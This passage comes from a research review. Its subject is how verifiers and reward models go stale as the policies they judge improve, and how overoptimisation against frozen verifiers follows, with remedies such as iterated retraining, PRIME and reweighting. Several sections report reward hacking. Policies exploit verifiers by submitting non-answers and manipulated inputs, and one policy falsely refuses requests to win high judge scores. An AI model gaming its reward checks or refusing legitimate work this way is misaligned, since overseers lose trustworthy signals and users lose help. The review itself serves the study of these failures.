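With supervised fine-tuning, old data accounts for a little over a third of the loss. The share varies widely between base models, from 0.3 of 4.1 points for Llama-3.1-8B to all of the small loss for Mistral-24B. Each accuracy comes from 2,500 pairs and has a standard error of about one point, so any one of the supervised gains could be due to chance. But all five gains, including the two on MMLU-Pro, are positive, which suggests a real effect of one or two points.

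With DPO and the combined loss, the accuracy lost by training on old data is larger than the observed drop from weak to strong outputs, because new verifiers judge strong outputs more accurately than old verifiers judge weak ones. The drop in an old verifier's accuracy can therefore understate the damage. Ministral-8B with DPO was only 1.6 points less accurate on strong outputs than on weak ones, but retraining would have raised its accuracy on strong outputs by 4.3 points.

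RefreshAdvantage may measure more than freshness, since strong models' outputs could be better training data for any purpose. If so, a verifier trained on them should also improve on weak models' outputs. Ministral-8B with the combined loss improved by 2.1 points on weak outputs, so perhaps only 5.5 points of its 7.6-point RefreshAdvantage are specific to strong outputs. The supervised verifiers instead became 1.6 to 3.3 points worse on weak outputs after training on strong ones. This suggests they specialised somewhat in the models they learned from, though this brought little benefit on strong outputs.

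CompatibilityShift also suggests that verifiers specialise. In eight of the nine cases, the new verifier was more accurate on strong outputs than on weak ones, although the untrained base models were less accurate on strong outputs.

For all three base models, a verifier trained with the combined loss on old outputs beat a supervised verifier trained on new outputs by 9 to 18 points on strong outputs, so the training method mattered much more than the age of the data. This supports the claim that supervised fine-tuning limits generalisation, but it doesn't show that reinforcement learning is needed, because the better verifier was also trained offline on a static dataset.

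### New questions

Singh and colleagues also tested each verifier on new outputs to questions from its training data. Comparing this with its accuracy on unseen questions isolates the effect of the question, because the policies are the same:

QuestionGen = accuracy on unseen questions − accuracy on seen questions

On DeepScaleR, 17 of the 18 verifiers did worse on unseen questions. The average drop was 4.9 points, slightly more than the 4.1-point average drop from old outputs. The largest drop was 10.2 points, for Mistral-24B with the combined loss, which fell from 81.3% to 71.1% on strong outputs.

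The unseen questions were not much harder in themselves. The untrained Ministral-8B and Mistral-24B each scored within half a point of the same result on both sets, and Llama-3.1-8B scored at most 1.7 points lower on the unseen questions. One likely explanation is that a verifier partly remembers the answers to its training questions, though the experiment does not test this.

Verifiers trained with supervised fine-tuning lost the least accuracy in five of six comparisons. This overstates how well they generalise, because they were often less accurate to begin with. On unseen questions, the new supervised version of Mistral-24B lost only 2.4 points and the DPO version lost 9.4, but the DPO version was still 22 points more accurate.

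### Continuing to train an old verifier

Instead of starting again, a developer can keep training an old verifier on newer outputs. Singh and colleagues tried this with DPO. They took old verifiers that had made three passes over the weak outputs and gave them one further pass over the strong ones. These are the accuracies on strong outputs to unseen questions:

| Base model | Old verifier | After further training | New verifier from scratch |
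|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.9 | 37.2 | 40.9 |
| Ministral-8B | 54.9 | 54.8 | 59.2 |
| Mistral-24B | 65.4 | 66.1 | 69.7 |

The verifiers trained from scratch are still 3.7, 4.3 and 3.7 points more accurate than the further-trained ones, so the accuracies do not support the paper's conclusion that the advantage of retraining from scratch "largely disappears". The near-zero values that the paper reports for Ministral-8B and Mistral-24B match the further-trained verifier's improvement over the old one, not the advantage of retraining from scratch. They mean that further training hardly helped on strong outputs.

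The paper also reports that further training brought FutureProof closer to zero for every model. For Ministral-8B, this happened because accuracy on weak outputs fell from 56.4% to 55.3% while accuracy on strong outputs stayed the same. A verifier can therefore improve on this measure without judging new outputs more accurately.

This is a weak test of further training in general, because the verifiers trained from scratch made three passes over the strong outputs and the others made one.

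### Stronger models make subtler mistakes

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, studied how stronger policies affect verifiers that had no verifier training. They prompted 15 models to judge one another's solutions as correct or incorrect. On maths problems, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B. To make the comparison fair, they used only problems that every policy had got wrong at least once. Nearly all the verifiers showed the same pattern, which also appeared on knowledge questions and verbal reasoning. Correct solutions by stronger policies were slightly easier to recognise.

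Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the kinds of mistakes models make. Weak models often contradict themselves, which a verifier can notice without solving the problem. Strong models more often make one early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and reason consistently from it, as in the cable solution that missed the word "each". When another language model searched the solutions for surface errors such as contradictions, it found fewer in those from stronger models.

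Harder problems, by contrast, made verifiers reject more correct solutions. Verifiers tend to solve the problem themselves and compare their answer with the solution's. In 39.1% of the wrongful rejections on hard problems, the verifier had made a mistake in its own answer.

The fall from 68% to 17% is far larger than any loss in Singh and colleagues' experiment. Zhou and colleagues' two policies differ more in ability, but the tasks also differ. Singh and colleagues' verifiers are always given one correct and one wrong output, so a verifier that rates both highly can still pick the correct one. Zhou and colleagues' verifiers are given a single solution and accept it if they rate it highly. Accuracy on pairs may therefore look stable while a verifier accepts more and more wrong solutions. This matters most when the verifier's yes-or-no verdict is the reward for training a policy.

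*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) contains the largest reported fall in score for a fine-tuned verifier. Mathematicians marked each of the 1,860 steps in 200 solutions to recent olympiad problems, written by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a process reward model, scored 78.3 for finding the first wrong step on ProcessBench but 37.3 on these solutions.

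Old training data is only one possible reason. The problems are harder, and 78.5% of the solutions are open-ended, many of them proofs, so the verifier cannot rely on a known final answer. The marking is also strict, and a step counts as wrong if it uses a result without justifying it. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a general model of the same size with no training as a process reward model, scored 16.4, so the specialised training still seems to have helped, even on solutions by much stronger models.

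Pandit and colleagues found that the weaker verifiers failed by marking nearly every step as correct, which fits Zhou and colleagues' results. A capable enough verifier can find many of the mistakes they miss. GPT-5 scored 69.7, although some of the solutions it judged were its own.

### Tests on other kinds of reward model

Comparing different model families only approximates training, where one policy changes gradually. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) comes closer by testing reward models on responses from Llama-3-8B before and after several rounds of DPO training, with GPT-4 deciding which response in each pair was better. An explicit reward model, trained to output a score, was consistently more accurate than an implicit one, which is a DPO-trained model used as a verifier. Liu and colleagues report that the implicit models' accuracy dropped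 by up to 7% on another policy's responses.

This does not contradict the good results of DPO in Singh and colleagues' experiment, because they used DPO to train verifiers to write better judgements, whereas an implicit reward model does not write judgements.

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) finds that implicit reward models are less robust than explicit ones when the wording of responses changes, but do as well or better when the subject changes. The 2024 paper had found them worse on new prompts too. The two papers used different data and base models, so their results don't establish which kind of reward model generalizes better to new questions.

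For process reward models that predict the policy's chance of success, *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) separates the effect of a change of policy from the model's own error. Let r be the verifier's score for a partial solution, q₁ the old policy's chance of finishing it correctly and q₂ the new policy's chance:

r − q₂ = (r − q₁) + (q₁ − q₂)

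Suppose the old policy succeeds 30% of the time, the new one succeeds 70% of the time, and the verifier predicts 35%. Its total error on the new policy is −35 points, with +5 from misjudging the old policy and −40 from the change of policy. Even a verifier that predicted the old policy's success rate perfectly would be 40 points too low for the new one. The change of policy adds no such error in Singh and colleagues' experiment, because whether a final answer is correct does not depend on which policy wrote it.

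A fixed reward model trained on a weaker model's behavior can still help a much stronger model. *AgentRM* (2025) describes a reward model for tasks that require a series of actions, trained on situations that LLaMA-3-8B had reached. Using it to select among LLaMA-3-70B's attempts raised that model's performance by 12.6 points. This result doesn't show how much accuracy the reward model lost when judging the larger model. Measuring that would require comparing it with a reward model trained on the larger model's attempts.

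## What happens when a policy is trained against a frozen verifier?

The policies in these comparisons produced outputs that differed from the verifiers' training data, but they never received rewards from those verifiers. Reinforcement learning against a frozen verifier, whose weights stay fixed throughout, steers a policy towards the verifier's mistakes because it makes high-scoring outputs more likely, including those the verifier scores too highly.

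Write the verifier's score as r = r* + δ, where r* is the true reward and δ is the verifier's error on that output. Developers often subtract a penalty of λ times the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved. It is the average of log(p₁ / p₀) over the new policy's outputs, with p₀ for the old policy and p₁ for the new one, as before. The policy that does best under this penalty has

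p₁(y | x) = p₀(y | x) · exp(r*(x, y) / λ) · exp(δ(x, y) / λ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose two outputs are equally good and start out equally likely, but the verifier overrates one of them by 1 point. With λ = 0.25, the overrated output ends up about 55 times as likely as the other.

Training against a frozen verifier can leave the policy worse than it was before. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) restates a definition by Skalse and colleagues, in which a verifier's reward is hackable if some change of policy raises the average verifier reward while lowering the average true reward. Few imperfect verifiers are unhackable by this definition because, except in trivial cases, the two rewards would have to rank all the policies under consideration in the same order. In practice, the harm depends on whether training produces such a change.

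### The frozen reward model in Atari games

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) describes agents trained to play nine video games without seeing the game score. A reward model learned from up to 6,800 labels, each marking which of two clips of about 1.7 seconds showed better play. In most experiments, a program derived the labels from the true score. As the agent improved, new clips of its play were labeled and the reward model kept learning.

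The researchers then froze the finished reward model from the best run and trained a new agent against it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better in any game, though it should have had an easier task with a good reward model from the start. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye it did much worse, and the predicted reward rose dramatically while the game score collapsed. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) reproduced one of these plots and argued for continuing feedback during training, so that people can correct loopholes as the agent finds them.

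The frozen reward model had learned from the whole history of a successful agent, but a new agent could still reach situations that the old one had not. When the reward model kept learning, Ibarz and colleagues saw only temporary drops in the score, because new labels penalised an exploit once it became common. In these games, supervised updates prevented lasting reward hacking without any reinforcement learning for the reward model itself.

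### Scaling laws for overoptimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the same effect in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's labels for 100,000 pairs of outputs. They then optimised policies against the smaller models and checked the results with the gold model.

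The gold reward first rose and then fell. Two formulas fitted the curves:

best-of-n: R(d) = d · (α − β · d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (α − β · log d)

R is the average gold reward, counted from 0 for the initial policy, and d is the square root of the KL divergence from that policy. The coefficient α sets how fast the reward grows at first, and β sets how strongly further optimisation erodes the gain. Both are fitted numbers that depend on the method and the reward model. For best-of-n, the divergence follows from n alone:

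KL = log n − (n − 1) / n

With α = 1 and β = 0.25, values chosen only for illustration, best-of-n gives:

| n | KL | d | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The user would do best to stop at about 147 samples. For reinforcement learning with α = 1 and β = 0.5, the reward peaks at 1.36 when the divergence is 7.4 and falls back to its starting value of 0 when the divergence is 55. At a divergence of 100, the reward is −1.5.

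Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000 and confirmed it at n = 60,000. The reinforcement-learning formula has a known flaw near d = 0, where its slope is infinite. Larger reward models had smaller values of β, so policies optimised against them lost less to overoptimisation. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were hardly better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence as one with 1.2 billion.

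Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to distribution shift, as in the earlier example of summary length. Random noise in the scores cannot explain it. If the score is the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance, an output that scores 2 points above average is on average only 1 point better. Selecting higher scores then improves the output less than the scores suggest, but it never makes the output worse on average. If they are right, β mostly reflects distribution shift, while noise lowers α.

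### What later work confirmed and changed

The reinforcement-learning formula also describes training without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied it to DPO and similar methods, using win rates judged by GPT-4 as the true reward. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic function of the divergence.

Gao and colleagues had found no clean law for the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one from a simplified model in which every possible response has an independent, normally distributed true reward:

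gain ≤ σ · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

Here σ is the standard deviation of the true reward, K is the largest divergence allowed, M is the number of labelled comparisons, and p is the chance that a given response is relevant to a given prompt. If σ = 1, p = 0.01 and M = 100,000, the gain cannot exceed 3.9, no matter how far the policy moves. With a million comparisons, the limit rises only to 4.5.

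The limit holds for any way of fitting the reward model, so in this setting a better training method cannot replace more data. But the setting assumes that the reward of one response carries no information about another's, so a verifier cannot learn a general rule. Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted shape with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The predicted shape explained 97% to 99% of the variation.

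Training a policy against a frozen verifier can also do more damage than using the verifier to filter outputs. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a verifier accepted 69.5% of the initial policy's outputs, but only 30.5% of all outputs were correct. After 20 rounds of GRPO, using 320 sampled responses in total, it accepted 99.4% and only 2.2% were correct. The pattern was the same for all five random seeds. The policy had concentrated on wrong outputs that the verifier accepted. The verifier appears to have accepted essentially every correct output at the start, so if training had only removed the rejected outputs, correctness would have risen to about 44%, much as in the earlier base-rate example.

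### Better test scores, worse training

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) studies verifiers that compare a policy's final answer with an answer key, which is easier than judging a solution without one. A rule-based verifier uses hand-written rules to compare the answers, while a model-based verifier is a language model, which can more easily recognise that 45° and π/4 are the same angle.

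The static test contained 8,000 answers to questions from four maths datasets. GPT-4o labelled the answers, and its labels agreed closely with human judgements. For the strongest policy, at least 99% of the answers the rule-based verifiers accepted were right (their precision), but they accepted only 78% to 95% of the right answers (their recall), depending on the verifier and dataset. Recall was lower for stronger policies, which solve more of the problems whose answers are hard to match by rule.

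To recover the missed answers, the researchers built a hybrid verifier in which a language model rechecks whatever the rules reject. The language model can only add acceptances, so it can do harm only by accepting wrong answers.

They also fine-tuned one such model, with 1.5 billion parameters, by rejection sampling. The model wrote judgements of answers to 1,000 questions, and they trained it on about 20,000 judgements whose verdicts matched GPT-4o's. On answers that the rules had not accepted, fine-tuning raised its average recall from 0.49 to 0.62 and precision from 0.68 to 0.73.

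Next they trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO against different frozen verifiers. One was General-Verifier, a fine-tuned generative verifier of the same size from another group. The DeepscaleR and Skywork-OR1 columns show the policy's average accuracy on six maths benchmarks after training on those datasets, at each run's best checkpoint. The last column shows its accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, after training on a general science dataset.

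| Verifier used as reward | Precision | Recall | DeepscaleR | Skywork-OR1 | Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules only | – | – | 55.0 | 58.7 | 41.4 |
| Rules and untrained 1.5B model | 0.68 | 0.49 | 57.3 | – | – |
| Rules and fine-tuned 1.5B model | 0.73 | 0.62 | 55.6 | 55.5 | 35.9 |
| Rules and General-Verifier | 0.90 | 0.86 | 57.0 | 60.6 | 45.0 |

The fine-tuned verifier scored higher than its untrained version on the static test but worked less well as a reward for training. On science questions, the policy trained against the fine-tuned verifier ended slightly below its starting accuracy of 36.4%.

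Huang and colleagues detected the hacking by comparing two reward curves. At every checkpoint, they sampled answers to 1,000 training questions and had both the verifier and GPT-4o judge them. On DeepscaleR, the two rewards stayed close until about iteration 450, when the verifier's reward surged, GPT-4o's fell steeply, and the policy's benchmark accuracy collapsed. The curves separated at about step 400 on Skywork-OR1 and after about 200 steps on the science data. In most of the exploits, the verifier accepted outputs that contained no meaningful answer.

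Only one verifier in the table failed this way, but it failed on all three datasets. General-Verifier, which had the best static scores, trained the policy without detected hacking. Static scores are therefore somewhat useful, but they did not predict the other verifier's failure.

The researchers then tested the verifiers directly with 13 kinds of manipulated non-answer to 471 problems. Every generative verifier accepted some of them. Of six representative kinds, fine-tuning made the 1.5B model more vulnerable to five and less vulnerable to one. The success rate for one of those five rose from 21.7% to 35.0%. Larger models were generally harder to fool, but a 72B maths model still accepted 12% on average. The two discriminative verifiers, both from the xVerify family, accepted at most 1.1% of any of the six kinds.

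This test didn't reliably predict the training results either. The untrained 1.5B model and General-Verifier both had serious weaknesses that the policy never exploited during training. Huang and colleagues suspect that the policy was too weak to find the untrained model's weaknesses. If so, the same frozen verifier could fail when used to train a stronger policy.

In a further run, the larger xVerify model served as the model-based part of the hybrid verifier. Its reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout. Huang and colleagues argue that written reasoning makes a verifier easier to manipulate, because misleading text can steer the reasoning before the verdict. But xVerify also differed in size and training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

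### Frozen verifiers trained by reinforcement learning

Huang and colleagues' failed verifier had learned by supervised fine-tuning, which leaves open whether reinforcement learning would have made it sturdier. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested this on open-ended requests, which have no answer key. A large model, gpt-oss-120b, acted as the gold judge and scored responses from 0 to 9. Smaller Qwen3 models learned to predict its scores in three ways:

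- Supervised judges gave a score directly, with no written reasoning.
- Judges trained only by reinforcement learning wrote their own reasoning, and GRPO rewarded them for scores close to the gold judge's.
- Distilled judges first copied the gold judge's written reasoning by supervised fine-tuning and then trained with GRPO.

All the judges stayed frozen while three policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters trained against them for up to 1,200 steps. Agreement with the gold judge is on a scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is chance:

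| Frozen judge | Agreement on the static test | Policy's gold score during training |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised, 14B | 87.8 | Rises, then falls sharply |
| Reinforcement learning only, 4B | 85.1 | Similar hacking pattern |
| Reinforcement learning only, 8B | 86.0 | Similar hacking pattern |
| Distilled, 4B | 85.9 | Rises to a high level |
| Distilled, 8B | 89.3 | Rises to a high level |

So reinforcement learning alone did not make a judge safe to freeze. Judges trained this way generated their own reasoning and were rewarded for reaching the right score, but the policies still learned to exploit them. The difference in gold scores came from supervised training on the gold judge's reasoning. In the distilled judges, GRPO mainly reduced malformed judgements, from 5–10% to under 1%. The 4B distilled judge also did better than the 14B supervised one despite agreeing less with the gold judge,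 so a static test again failed to rank verifiers by their value in training.

However, the high gold scores came from a trick rather than better responses. The researchers read more than 100 outputs of a Llama-3.1-8B policy trained against the 4B distilled judge, and throughout them the policy declined the request and added text that falsely justified the refusal. Both judges scored these refusals highly, and the gold judge continued to do so even after the researchers changed its instructions to guard against the trick. The policy also scored 89.6% on the creative-writing part of a public benchmark judged by GPT-4.1, above several far stronger models.

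A stronger judge is therefore an unreliable check when it shares some of the frozen judge's weaknesses. Gao and colleagues had warned that their laws might break down once policies could deliberately manipulate a reward model. They thought their own models were too weak to do this.

These results seem to conflict with Huang and colleagues' finding that discriminative verifiers are more robust, because the judges without reasoning were easy to exploit here. But the tasks are very different. Matching a short answer to a key leaves less room for error than rating the quality of an open-ended response.

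Liu, Yu and colleagues did not update any judge during policy training, so their experiment does not show how much updating one would have helped. The fixed-verifier ablation in *RL Tango* addresses that question more directly.

### Keeping a frozen verifier usable

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the true reward rises before it falls, so a frozen verifier can be useful if training stops early enough. The verifier's score keeps rising, so developers need an independent measure of the true reward to know when to stop. In Huang and colleagues' DeepscaleR run, the best checkpoint before the collapse was still slightly better than training with rules alone. On Skywork-OR1, even the best checkpoint was 3.2 points worse than with rules alone, so stopping early would not have been enough.

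Aouad and colleagues propose setting the divergence limit in advance, in proportion to log(pM). Ten times as many comparisons would then raise the limit by only about 2.3 units.

Another option is to reduce the verifier's influence as training proceeds. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) trained a video-editing agent on a mixture of outcome rewards and process rewards. With a constant weight on the process reward, the agent kept gathering evidence and often failed to deliver a result. It ran out of room in 44.1% of attempts, compared with 0.3% under the outcome reward alone. When the weight was gradually lowered, average performance on three types of task was 0.568, about the same as the 0.559 from the outcome reward alone. On a fourth type, the improvement over the untrained agent was 0.141 instead of 0.050. The process reward was useful early on, but lowering its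 weight requires a trustworthy outcome reward for the rest of training.

KL penalties have a weaker record than their popularity suggests. Gao and colleagues found that a penalty made the policy settle at a smaller divergence but did not improve the gold reward at any given divergence. The penalty therefore worked like early stopping, although they caution that this may depend on training settings. Liu, Yu and colleagues tried four penalty strengths between 0.001 and 0.1 with their 14B supervised judge and saw similar reward hacking with all four.

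An ensemble scores each output with several reward models and combines the scores, for instance by taking their average or minimum. If three models score an output 9, 4 and 3, taking the minimum prevents a mistaken 9 from earning a high reward. Aouad and colleagues cite earlier work as evidence that robust ensembles can mitigate overoptimisation. Ensembles protect less well against mistakes that their models share, such as the bias towards lists in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiment.

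Developers can also replace the frozen verifier before the policy has moved too far. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit of doing this with new feedback. If training covers a total distance d in k equal stages, with a newly trained reward model for each, their formula becomes

R(d) = d · (α − β · log d + β · log k)

With the earlier values of α = 1 and β = 0.5, a policy that moves a distance of 10 ends at −1.5 if it is trained against one frozen model, but would end at 5.4 if it were trained against four successive models. The extra term depends on β, so new reward models would offset the damage from distribution shift but not the loss from noise. This extrapolation assumes that the distances add up and that each new reward model is as good for its stage as the first one was.

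## Does supervised retraining on new outputs solve the problem?

Gao and colleagues only estimated the gain from a series of new reward models, by extending a formula. Other researchers have built systems that renew or reweight the reward model's training data but keep a supervised loss. Their results help show whether the static dataset or supervised learning causes more of the reward model's errors on new outputs.

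### Repeated rounds of feedback

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) credits Christiano and colleagues with showing in 2017 that it is important to keep improving the reward model while the policy trains. It adds that a reward model trained alongside one policy may not work for a completely new one, which Ibarz and colleagues also showed with Atari agents.

In iterated RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), language model developers repeat the rounds that Casper and colleagues describe, each time with new preferences between the current policy's outputs. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) traces this approach to Bai and colleagues (2022), who wanted to fix a reward model that was unreliable for high-scoring outputs. Bai and colleagues blamed a lack of training data in that range, and a policy moves into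 that range as it learns to raise its score.

Wolf and colleagues tested how well these rounds of retraining work, using a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model in place of human labellers. In each round, a 410-million-parameter policy wrote pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, and the gold model marked the better response in each pair. They then trained a new reward model with 70 or 160 million parameters on these labels, and trained the policy against it for 6,000 steps. They ran four rounds, with eight random seeds for most configurations.

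The reward models became more robust from round to round, and the policy's gold reward rose. For most configurations, the improvement diminished after three rounds. After four rounds, every configuration still showed a small amount of overoptimisation.

Combining the labels from all rounds worked much better than using only the latest labels or drawing a fixed-size sample from all rounds. The amount of data may matter as much here as its age. By the fourth round, the combined dataset covered 4,000 instructions and the other two covered 1,000 each, fewer than the roughly 2,000 comparisons that Gao and colleagues' reward models needed. Wolf and colleagues did not compare these options with using all the labels on the first policy's outputs, which would have shown how much the newer outputs contributed.

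Even with a better reward model, policies carried over from the previous round often failed to recover from early overoptimisation. Restarting from the original policy in each round was more reliable, but it limited how far the policy could improve.

A reward model retrained on too few new outputs can also be exploited. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) trained a process reward model on the policy's own rollouts over three iterations. When the reward model was trained on only 10,000 rollouts, the reward it assigned kept rising while the policy's success rate peaked and then fell.

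### Updating the reward model on every batch

The reward model falls out of date between rounds of retraining. *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes PRIME, a method that instead updates the reward model on every batch of policy outputs. PRIME was designed for maths and coding, where a program can check each final result.

Cui and colleagues wanted a reward for each part of a solution, but new step labels would have been too expensive. They estimate that automatic step labels need about ten times as many rollouts as labels for whole solutions. They therefore used an implicit process reward model, an idea from *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024). It consists of a language model that keeps learning and a frozen reference copy. Write q for the learning model's probabilities and q₀ for the reference's. The reward for token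 yₜ of a solution is

r(yₜ) = β · log[ q(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) / q₀(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ]

The reward for the whole solution, R(y), is the sum of its token rewards. The verifier's score is σ(R(y)), and training uses the same cross-entropy loss as Cobbe and colleagues, with a label only for the final answer. Suppose a solution has 200 tokens and the learning model assigns each one a probability 10% higher than the reference model does. With β = 0.05, the value in the paper, R(y) is 0.95 and the score is 0.72. The loss is 0.33 if the answer is correct and 1.28 if it is wrong.

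One cycle of training works as follows:

1. The policy writes four solutions to each of 256 problems, and a program marks them.
2. PRIME drops the problems on which the policy's success rate falls outside a chosen range. This removes very easy and very hard problems and balances the reward model's training data.
3. The reward model scores every token of the remaining solutions, then trains on their marks.
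4. PRIME compares each solution's token rewards and its mark with the averages for the other solutions to the same problem. If only one of four solutions is correct, its mark counts for +1 and each wrong solution's mark for −1/3.
5. The policy trains on the sum of the two comparisons, and the cycle starts again with new solutions.

The most direct test of updating used EurusPRM, a reward model already trained on 500,000 examples generated by Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models. Cui and colleagues trained one policy with a frozen copy of EurusPRM and another with a copy that kept learning from new labelled outputs. They measured each reward model's accuracy by how often it scored a correct solution above a wrong one. The frozen model's accuracy started high and gradually fell as the policy changed, while the updated model's accuracy rose. The policy trained with the updated model also gave more correct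 answers in training and scored higher on benchmarks. Both reward models started from the same weights and used a supervised loss, so the new labelled outputs must explain the difference.

A third run did better still, although its reward model started as a copy of the policy's starting model, with no earlier training as a reward model. Cui and colleagues suspect that this reduced distribution shift, because the reward model learned only from the current policy's outputs. If so, skipping the earlier training was better than training on the 500,000 examples from other models.

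These are the scores from the main experiment, averaged over seven maths and coding benchmarks:

| Training | Steps | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0 | 28.8 |
| Marks only | 240 | 36.9 |
| PRIME | 240 | 41.0 |
| PRIME | 592 | 43.9 |

The reward model starts identical to its reference, so at first it gives every token a reward of 0. If it never learned, PRIME would be the same as training on marks alone. The 4.1-point gap at 240 steps is therefore the benefit of a reward model that learns during training, but it does not show how PRIME would compare with a good frozen one. In 800-step runs, the gap was 3.7 points.

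PRIME needs no labels beyond the marks already used to train the policy. Each step took longer: by the paper's timings, 680 seconds instead of 531, which is 28% more (the paper's text gives 24%). But PRIME reached the same training reward in 40% of the steps, so it needed only about half the total time.

The comparison favours retraining in one respect, because the marks come from an answer key or test cases and also count directly towards the policy's reward. A policy that exploits the learned reward model by writing wrong solutions still loses the reward for correctness. Human preferences offer no such safeguard, and nobody could collect them for 1,024 solutions per cycle. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) states that PRIME works only for tasks with a binary outcome. That may be too strict, because Cui and colleagues' reward for code is the share of test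 cases passed.

The labels also don't show where a solution went wrong. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) points out that an implicit process reward model is trained on the total score for a complete solution but is then used to score unfinished ones. Many ways of dividing that total among the tokens fit the labels equally well.

### Reweighting the old labels

Ackermann and colleagues avoid the cost of new labels by reusing the old ones. Their argument about misspecification implies that a reward model should fit the outputs the current policy writes, even if it then fits the older ones less well. Off-policy corrected reward modelling does this by giving each stored pair a weight:

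w = [ p₁(y⁺ | x) · p₁(y⁻ | x) ] / [ p₀(y⁺ | x) · p₀(y⁻ | x) ]

loss = −w · log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

As before, p₀ is the policy that wrote the stored outputs and p₁ is the current one. The loss on each stored pair is multiplied by the ratio of the pair's probability under p₁ to its probability under p₀, so a pair that p₁ is three times as likely to write counts three times as much. The average weighted loss over p₀'s pairs then equals the average ordinary loss over p₁'s pairs. The probability of the labeller's preference cancels out of the ratio because it depends on the two texts and not on which policy wrote them.

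This works only if the two policies overlap. In the earlier example of summary length, no weighting of the old summaries could teach a reward model about 500-word summaries, because none of the old ones is longer than 300 words.

Even when the policies overlap, a few pairs can dominate the loss. If the new policy makes every token 10% more likely, a pair of 100-token outputs has a weight of about 190 million. Ackermann and colleagues prove a bound on the corrected reward model's error that includes a term proportional to W / √N, where W is the largest possible weight and N is the number of labelled pairs. If W grows tenfold, keeping that term the same takes 100 times as many pairs.

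To control this, they used flattened weights in all their language-model experiments:

flattened w = [ P₁ / (0.9 · P₀ + 0.1 · P₁) ]^0.001

P₀ and P₁ are the probabilities of the pair under the two policies. The part in brackets cannot exceed 10, and the tiny exponent moves every weight closer to 1. The pair whose weight was 190 million now has a weight of about 1.002. If every token had instead become half as likely, the weight would be 0.87. In practice, the method slightly discounts outputs that the policy has moved away from, which is a much weaker correction than the theory requires.

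The results were nevertheless good. Ackermann and colleagues trained each policy in three stages and retrained the reward model before the second and third. A gold reward model with 8 billion parameters supplied the original labels and judged how often the final outputs beat reference responses:

| Task and policy | Frozen reward model | Corrected reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 73.6% |
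| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Chatbot, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Chatbot, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 69.5% |

Only the first row averages several random seeds. The largest gain, for Pythia 2.8B, partly reflects a weak baseline, since DPO on the stored pairs reached 64.8% without a separate reward model. With GPT-4.1 nano as labeller and judge instead of the gold model, the win rate for Pythia 1B rose from 57.0% to 70.4%. Retraining added 19% to the running time.

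However, the method also changes the KL penalty, which now applies to the distance from the policy at the end of the previous stage instead of from the starting policy. In an ablation with one seed, standard training reached 59.6%. Moving the reference point while keeping the original reward model raised this to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. About two thirds of the improvement therefore came without any change to the reward model. Weakening the penalty in standard training did not match the full method.

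The weights may not account for all of the remaining 4.2 points either. The ablations don't include a reward model retrained with every weight set to 1. Such a model would make somewhat different mistakes from the first one, as the models trained from different seeds did in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiment. That difference alone might stop the policy from exploiting the same mistake throughout.

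Retraining on new outputs can make results worse when the labels are unreliable. The same paper tested an earlier method that samples ten new responses to each prompt and groups those with equivalent meanings. If the largest group has at least four responses, the method labels a response from it as better than one from another group. Retraining on these labels gave win rates of 57.1% for Pythia 1B and 72.8% for Qwen2.5 on summaries, both lower than with the frozen reward model.

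### Adapting with unlabelled outputs

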